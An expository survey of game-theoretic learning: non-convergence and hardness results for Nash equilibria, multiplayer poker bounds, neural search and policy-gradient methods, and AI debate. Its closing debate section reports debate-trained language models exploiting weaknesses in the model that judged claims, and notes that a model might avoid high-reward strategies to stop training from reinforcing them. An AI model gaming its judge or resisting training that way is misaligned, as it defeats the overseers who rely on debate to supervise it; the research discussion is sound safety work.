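Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) show in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that convergence fails in some games even when players know each other's payoffs. Their theorem covers every continuous, deterministic process in which the next strategies depend only on the current ones. The main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a six-sided loop. The loop surrounds a hole, but the space of all strategy pairs has none. No such process can therefore move every starting point steadily towards the loop while leaving the loop in place, just as a drumhead cannot be pushed onto its rim without tearing.

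The result extends to ε-approximate equilibria, with ε up to about 0.09 for payoffs between 0 and 1. The set of problematic games for these approximate equilibria has positive volume, so such games are not just numerical coincidences.

However, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show how much the theorem for exact equilibria depends on its definition of convergence. A process that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it from every starting point does converge. The theorem does not rule this out, because the process's target is that one equilibrium rather than the whole loop. But the process is a poor model of learning, since computing even its first step is as hard as finding an equilibrium.

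A similar obstacle can arise in two-player zero-sum games if payoffs are not linear in each player's strategy. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) study local equilibria, from which no small change of strategy brings a first-order gain. They construct a game with quadratic payoffs whose local equilibria form a six-sided loop and one separate point. No continuous, deterministic method can leave all of these points fixed and draw every starting point stably towards the set. This result covers gradient methods with momentum or predictions, but not randomized methods or those that aim for a single equilibrium.

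### Computational hardness

Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, as Chen and colleagues and Daskalakis and colleagues proved in work published in 2009. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because a path in a directed graph that has one end must have another. Following the path may take exponentially many steps, and researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time method solves every problem in the class. The hardness result also covers approximate equilibria if the permitted error shrinks in inverse proportion to a power of the game's size.

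Hartline points out that simulating self-play is itself an algorithm, so if some learning rule always led to a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps that each take little computation, running it would solve a problem that is believed to be intractable. By contrast, a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium of a two-player game in polynomial time.

Hardness does not exclude a rule whose steps are each quick to compute but which needs exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. They prove the conjecture for the process that moves straight towards one equilibrium. For a more elaborate type of process, they show that if the steps were quick to compute, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which researchers also consider unlikely.

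### Zero-sum games between pairs of players

The two-player guarantee also holds in some games with more players. In a polymatrix game, each player picks one action and uses it in separate two-player games against several opponents, and the player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from these games. For example, three people could each show one coin and play matching pennies with both of the others. If all the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, the two-player proof still works.

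1. A fixed action's payoff is a sum over opponents, so it depends only on each opponent's average strategy. Correlation between opponents has no effect.
2. The players' average payoffs add up to c. If everyone uses their average strategy independently, the payoffs still add up to c.
3. The sum of all regrets is therefore equal to the sum of all players' gains from deviating alone from the average strategies.

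None of these gains is negative, so if each of n players has regret of at most ε, no player can gain more than nε. MacQueen and Wright state this bound, which gives the familiar 2ε for two players. The guarantee again applies to the average strategies. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* shows the current strategies cycling under multiplicative weights in a three-player game of this kind.

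Even in these games, an equilibrium strategy may not be safe. In MacQueen and Wright's example, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack either player 0 or each other. If player 0 defends, it gets 0 whatever the others do, but if it relaxes, it loses β to each player who attacks it. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out. If only one of them attacks the other, it takes β from the other.

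In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Neither attacker gains by being the only one to switch to attacking player 0, since it would win β from player 0 but lose β to the other attacker. But if both switch at once, player 0 loses 2β, whereas it would have lost nothing by defending.

### Games close to this kind, and multiplayer poker

MacQueen and Wright measure how far a game is from a polymatrix game in which the players' payoffs sum to a constant. Let δ be the largest difference between any player's payoff in the actual game and in the polymatrix game. If the learners have reached a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player in the actual game can gain more than 2(n + 1)δ by deviating from the average strategies.

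To limit losses against new opponents, they also need the strategies to be close to equilibrium within each pair. Let γ be the most that a player could gain in any one of the two-player games. A player who trained in self-play then loses at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

when the other players switch to any other independent strategies. In the example with the attackers, γ is β and δ is 0, so the bound equals the actual loss of 2β.

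These bounds may help explain why Brown and Sandholm's self-play program outperformed professionals at multiplayer no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019, even though no theorem guaranteed good play with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players use only a part of the game in which both δ and γ are small.

They could not check this in Texas hold'em, so they tested a three-player version of Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two betting rounds. They compared strategies from 30 runs of CFR+ with different starting points. Near these strategies, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bounds were 1.9 to 3.1 times the largest losses they measured when strategies from different runs played one another. The strategies were 0.013-equilibria or better, whereas a 2010 study had reached only a 0.130-equilibrium with CFR. A small version of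 Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which separately trained players often fail to understand each other, had much larger δ and γ.

This evidence supports the conjecture for a small poker game and for opponents who also learned through CFR+. It does not bound losses against arbitrary opponents or show that Texas hold'em has the same structure.

### Checking for equilibrium afterwards

Even without a guarantee in advance, a program can check whether a particular run has come close to a Nash equilibrium. The direct method computes each player's best response, which takes one pass through the game tree per player. Li and Huang (2026), in *When Are We Near Nash?*, instead obtain a bound mostly from totals that the solver can keep as it runs.

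For two players, the check uses the identity from the start of this section, in which a player's gain from deviating is their regret plus the payoff they lose when the correlation disappears. In Shapley's cycle, player 1's regret is 0 and the lost payoff is 0.594 − 0.378, so the check would correctly give a gain of about 0.217. In a sequential game, the sum of the positive counterfactual regrets is an upper limit on the regret. With three or more players, the bound includes another term for the difference between correlated and independent opponents.

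Li and Huang ran sixteen solvers on 64 two-player variants of Leduc poker that are not zero-sum, and kept the average strategies with the smallest bound on the gains from deviating. In 89% of the games, no player could gain more than 0.00001 by deviating from the result. The shares were 92% and 89% on two further sets of 64 games. Sychrovský and colleagues had reported 96% for a solver trained on such games, but they computed the exact gains at each checkpoint and counted the best result from each run.

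These checks do not contradict the hardness results, because they can only confirm a good result if a solver produces one, and in about a tenth of the games none of the sixteen solvers did.

### Weak and unfamiliar opponents

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the game's value on average against every opponent. A strategy from self-play earns at least the value minus the exploitability of the final strategy pair. Either strategy may not take full advantage of a weak opponent.

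The coin-tosser described earlier, for example, wins only half the rounds against someone who always shows heads. An equilibrium strategy gains from some of an opponent's mistakes but not others. In the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth, strictly worse action, where a tie scores 0, the even mixture scores 10/3 on average whenever the opponent uses that action, but it gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. A player who switched to paper would exploit this opponent, but would lose if the opponent changed to scissors.

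Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may not earn its equilibrium payoff against another equilibrium player. For example, two people trying to meet in Manhattan may each play an equilibrium strategy but pick different intersections. MacQueen and Wright mention that in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, the self-play program DORA did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that played like humans.

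## Games too large to tabulate

The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games assumes that a program keeps a separate strategy and regret totals for every decision point. No computer can hold such a table for Stratego, whose game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ states according to *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. Programs for games of this size instead use neural networks, which compute a strategy or a value from a description of the situation, so training in one situation also affects the output in similar ones.

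### Estimated regrets and missing averages

A network can only estimate regrets. Waugh, Morrill and colleagues (*Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation*, 2014) used a learned function to predict each action's regret and chose strategies from the predictions. They proved that self-play still converges to a Nash equilibrium if the function can eventually represent the true regrets. D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright (*Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms*, 2019) extended the analysis to exponential weights and other kinds of regret, such as swap regret. For regret matching, *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (2019) bounds the harm from estimation error in each round by the total difference between the true and estimated positive regrets.

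The earlier three-step proof for regret matching shows what this costs. Its middle sum was zero because the player chose actions in proportion to their true positive regrets. With estimates, the sum can be as large as the total error. If every estimate of an average regret is within δ of the truth, the K totals are off by at most Kδt together after t rounds. Adding this up over T rounds gives

average regret ≤ √(K/T + Kδ).

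More rounds shrink the first term toward zero, but not the second. With ten actions and an estimation error of δ = 0.001, the bound never falls below 0.1, which is a hundred times δ.

Networks also make averages hard to store, because averaging their weights does not average their strategies. Suppose a network has a single weight θ and shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It shows heads 50% of the time at θ = 0 and 98% at θ = 4, so the average strategy shows heads 74% of the time. The average weight, θ = 2, gives 88%. A program can store many past networks and draw one at random for each game, which reproduces the correct average but takes a lot of memory. It can instead train a second network to imitate the average, which adds another source of error.

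Most information sets never come up in training. A sampled play of Stratego passes through at most about 4,000 of them, while a single round of external sampling would have to visit more than 10²⁰⁰. Hannan consistency describes the limit of infinitely many visits, so it guarantees nothing about the strategy at an information set that play never reaches. That strategy depends entirely on how well the network generalises.

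### Search with learned values

Becker and Sunberg reduce the dependence on the network by searching again before every move. They released their method, Simultaneous AlphaZero, in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. It adapts AlphaZero, a program for turn-based games such as chess and Go, to two-player zero-sum Markov games with continuous states and no chance moves during play. Like AlphaZero, it trains a network on the results of a tree search and then uses the network to guide the next search.

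1. At each node, both players draw actions by regret matching, with uniform exploration at rate γ.
2. When play first reaches a node, the network supplies initial regrets and average strategies for it.
3. At depth D the search stops, and the network's value estimate replaces the rest of the game.
4. Each node passes its average payoff up to its parent, where the players update their regrets.

This is the older form of averaging, which fits the convergence proof.

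Becker and Sunberg's convergence result also relies on averaged payoffs and on exploration that keeps trying every pair of actions, although they remark that Hannan consistency is "precisely" what each node needs. Under these conditions, the action frequencies eventually come arbitrarily close to a 2D(D + 1)γ-equilibrium of the game that ends at depth D with the network's values as payoffs. The program leaves exploration out of the average it outputs, so the result does not directly cover that output.

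### The cost of a warm start

The initial regrets come from earlier searches of similar positions. Suppose the earlier search ran for T₁ rounds. The new search multiplies the estimated average regrets by n = wT₁, as if it had already played n rounds, and then plays T₂ rounds of its own. If each player has K actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the bound of Becker and Sunberg becomes

exploitability ≤ 2√K/√(n + T₂) + [n/(n + T₂)] × (4δ_u + 2δ_R + 2Kδ_σ).

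- The first term is the usual bound for two players who use regret matching, with the n borrowed rounds counted as real ones.
- δ_u is the largest difference between the payoffs of the old game and the new one. A regret is the difference between two payoffs, so it can be off by 2δ_u for each player.
- δ_R is the largest error in the network's estimates of the old average regrets.
- δ_σ is the largest error in its estimate of any action's probability in the old average strategies. These errors can add up over all 2K actions.

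The borrowed rounds have weight n/(n + T₂), which goes to zero as the search continues, so a fixed warm start preserves Hannan consistency. The weight w must also be small enough that the borrowed regrets are no larger than n rounds of regret matching could have produced.

With three actions, 100 borrowed rounds and 400 new ones, the bound is 0.157 if all three errors are 0.001, compared with 0.173 when starting from zero. If the errors are 0.01, the warm start raises the bound to 0.179, so it helps only when the estimates are good. The theorem also assumes the node is a fixed matrix with known payoffs, whereas the search uses running estimates for the actions the players did not take.

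### Errors in the learned values

Becker and Sunberg also bound the effect of errors in the network's values. They discount future payoffs by a factor β at each stage. Changing each entry of a payoff matrix by at most e changes the value of the game by at most e. Therefore, if the network's values are off by at most e, solving the preceding D stages exactly gives a value that is off by at most β^D e.

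Training alternates between searching and fitting the network to the results, and both steps add error. After k repetitions,

error ≤ ρ^k × (initial error) + (1 − ρ^k)/(1 − ρ) × (search error + fitting error).

If the search runs long enough, the search error is about Dγ times the range of payoffs, as in the earlier proof for SM-MCTS-A. The fitting error depends on the training loss, the number of sampled states and the complexity of the network. When we measure worst-case errors over all states, ρ is β^D. With β = 0.95, D = 5, γ = 0.01 and a payoff range of 1, the search error of 0.05 adds up to 0.22 over many repetitions.

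A sample of states cannot bound a worst-case error, so the main theorem is stated for an average error over a fixed distribution of states. Using an average multiplies ρ by a constant C, because the search reaches states that may be rare in the sample. The proof needs ρ, including this factor, to be below 1, which is a severe restriction. One step of the proof replaces the largest error over all sequences of D action pairs with the sum of the errors, so C grows with the number of sequences. With three actions per player and root-mean-square errors, C is at least 3^D. The discount factor would then have to be below 1/3, and payoffs three stages ahead would count for less than 4% of their size.

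The theorem also assumes that the training states come from this fixed distribution. Becker and Sunberg ran a version that takes its states from self-play, and they give no guarantee for that version.

### Pursuit and satellites

Becker and Sunberg tested the warm start on a pursuit game in which an attacker steers towards a goal and a defender tries to intercept. In a five-stage version, they compared 64 rounds of search with and without regrets from an earlier 64-round search. Starting with exact regrets and strategies reduced average exploitability from 0.251 to 0.150. The warm start still helped with errors of up to 0.1 in these regrets and strategies, but at 0.2 it did worse than starting from zero.

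Complete programs then played each other, with 50 simulated plays per search. In the second test game, an observer satellite tries to keep a target satellite in view, and the target can hide behind the Earth or in its shadow. The payoff is the quality of the observer's signal. The table gives the first program's average advantage when both programs play each side equally often.

| Comparison | Pursuit | Satellites |
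|---|---|---|
| Learned values against plain search | 0.60 | 1.48 |
| Learned values and warm starts against plain search | 0.60 | 2.78 |
| Learned values and warm starts against learned values alone | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The standard errors are about 0.01 for pursuit and 0.3 for satellites. In the pursuit game, most of the benefit came from the learned values. In the satellite game, learning helped the target but not the observer. The observer scored 14.63 when both sides used plain search, and 8.41 when only the target used learning. Against a target using plain search, an observer with learned values and warm starts scored 13.97.

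The warm starts used a weight of w = 0.025, and larger weights made play worse. Each result comes from a single trained model. Matches between these programs do not bound any program's exploitability.

### Policy gradients with hidden information

Policy-gradient methods learn from complete sampled plays. They adjust a network's weights to make actions that led to high payoffs more likely. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that the learning dynamics behind these methods can cycle in matrix games and games with hidden information.

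Their feedback also differs from the counterfactual values in CFR. In an earlier example, player 1 played Up with probability 0.1, and player 2 played Left with probability 0.8 and would then show tails with probability 0.75. With these probabilities, tails in the pennies stage has three possible values for player 1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value: payoff once play has reached the stage | 0.75 | 0.75 |
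| Counterfactual value: includes the opponent's probability of reaching it | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trajectory Q-value: includes both players' probabilities | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.06 |

We can estimate the trajectory Q-value directly from sampled plays if we count a play that does not reach the stage as zero. We then divide only by the probability of the current action, not by the probabilities of all the player's earlier actions, so the estimates do not grow with depth. But a stage the player avoids produces almost no feedback.

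*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* introduces QFR, a method that can learn from this feedback. QFR forces the players to explore, so every information set is reached with at least some minimum probability, and it uses lower learning rates at earlier decisions. As a result, the ratio between the trajectory and counterfactual values stays above a minimum and changes slowly. In the counterexample to SM-MCTS, this ratio jumped between 0 and 1 whenever player 1 switched between X and Y.

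QFR also adds a penalty of weight τ for uneven strategies, which gives the modified game a single equilibrium. With high probability, at least one of the first T strategy pairs is within order 1/√T of that equilibrium, in a measure that behaves like squared distance. The equilibrium's exploitability in the original game is of order τ, plus a term due to forced exploration.

The theorem does not identify the best pair. One can find it in a small game by regularly computing exploitability, but not in a game the size of Stratego. The theorem also applies only to strategies stored in tables, not to those represented by networks, and the learning rates it requires can be tiny. If each decision's rate must be at most a tenth of the next one's, the first of ten decisions has at most a billionth of the rate of the last. In tests on four small games, QFR used the same rate at every decision and still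 beat sampled CFR in all four. It beat Balanced FTRL in three and narrowly lost to it in liar's dice, with an exploitability of 0.174 against 0.167.

A fixed penalty leaves the final strategy exploitable. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises distance from a reference strategy and replaces the reference with each new solution. Suppose one action has a payoff of 1 and another has a payoff of 0, the reference mixes them evenly, and the penalty is half the relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The best strategy under this penalty chooses the better action with probability 0.88. When that strategy becomes the reference, the probability rises to 0.98, and after one more replacement it reaches 0.998.

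Yu and colleagues prove that each replacement brings the strategies strictly closer to equilibrium and that they converge to one, but only for a version that updates every decision point. They list no guarantee for NashPG itself, which learns from sampled plays. They also note that the guarantee for an earlier method, R-NaD, assumes an exact solution in every round and does not directly apply when R-NaD is used with networks. For explicitly stored strategies, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) proves a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/4) from sampled payoffs and extends the method to sequential games.

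Keeping the reference fixed is useful when a program trains further during a game. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, show that if the reference has exploitability ε and the penalty has weight η, the new equilibrium has exploitability of at most

ε + √(4ε/η), for payoffs no larger than 1 in size.

With η = 1, the bound is 0.21 for ε = 0.01 and 0.02 for ε = 0.0001, so it is useful only if the reference is already very close to equilibrium. It applies to further training on the whole game, and training on only one part can raise exploitability by more than this. The proof covers probabilities over complete plans or sequences of actions, while a network chooses an action separately at each decision point. In Battleship, a program with this extra training won more than 80% of games against one without it.

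### Games whose actions are sentences

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. If a whole argument counts as one action, the number of actions N is enormous, but the best regret bounds depend on N only through ln N. For texts of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693, and √(ln N/T), where T is the number of rounds, falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds. However, no program can store a separate weight for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

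Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, assume that the learner can call an oracle that finds the best action against the opponent's past play. Efficient methods can still have high regret if the oracle returns an exact best response. A smoothed oracle adds random noise to each action's total before picking the best, like the head starts in Perturbed Follow the Leader. Calling it once per round gives expected regret of order √(T ln N). Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, add a bound on swap regret that depends only on the number of good actions, if these always beat the rest.

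These results assume that the oracle finds the true maximum over all possible texts, which a language model cannot guarantee. Chen and colleagues loosely imitated the method with GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions, adding noise to the judge's scores and randomness to the debaters' replies. With both changes, verdicts were correct more often than in ordinary debates (one-tailed p = 0.045), but the researchers did not train the debaters or measure regret.

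In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument that a company could use to show that an AI research agent is safe. Its first main claim is that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium. As weak evidence, they cite efficient algorithms for a class of games small enough to tabulate, but they say it is uncertain whether gradient training would succeed in realistic time. They also need evidence that a model does not avoid high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, and nobody yet knows how to obtain it. SM-MCTS-A explores through random draws, whereas a language model's own behaviour affects which arguments it tries.

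An early experiment gives reason for doubt. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in a debate format on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The models consistently settled on degenerate strategies, such as exploiting weaknesses in the model that estimated whether claims were true.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that debaters can look up payoffs through an oracle. Its debaters do not know the judge's rule and learn about it only from verdicts on a series of questions. One debater proposes an answer and the other tries to refute it. The number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, because one debater suffers a loss that counts towards regret in every round except those with a correct answer and an irrefutable argument for it.

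The choice of objective affects how many mistakes the debaters make. If the responder minimises its worst-case number of lost debates, every strategy is equally good by that measure, since it may face irrefutable arguments in every round. In one example, debaters with this objective can average wrong answers in a quarter of all rounds, while debaters who minimise regret average at most 1.5 mistakes in total. But small regret is not always achievable. In another example, opposed debaters who minimise worst-case regret can be wrong in half the rounds, whereas cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

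A judge's errors can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which cooperating debaters can learn from a perfect judge with at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d.
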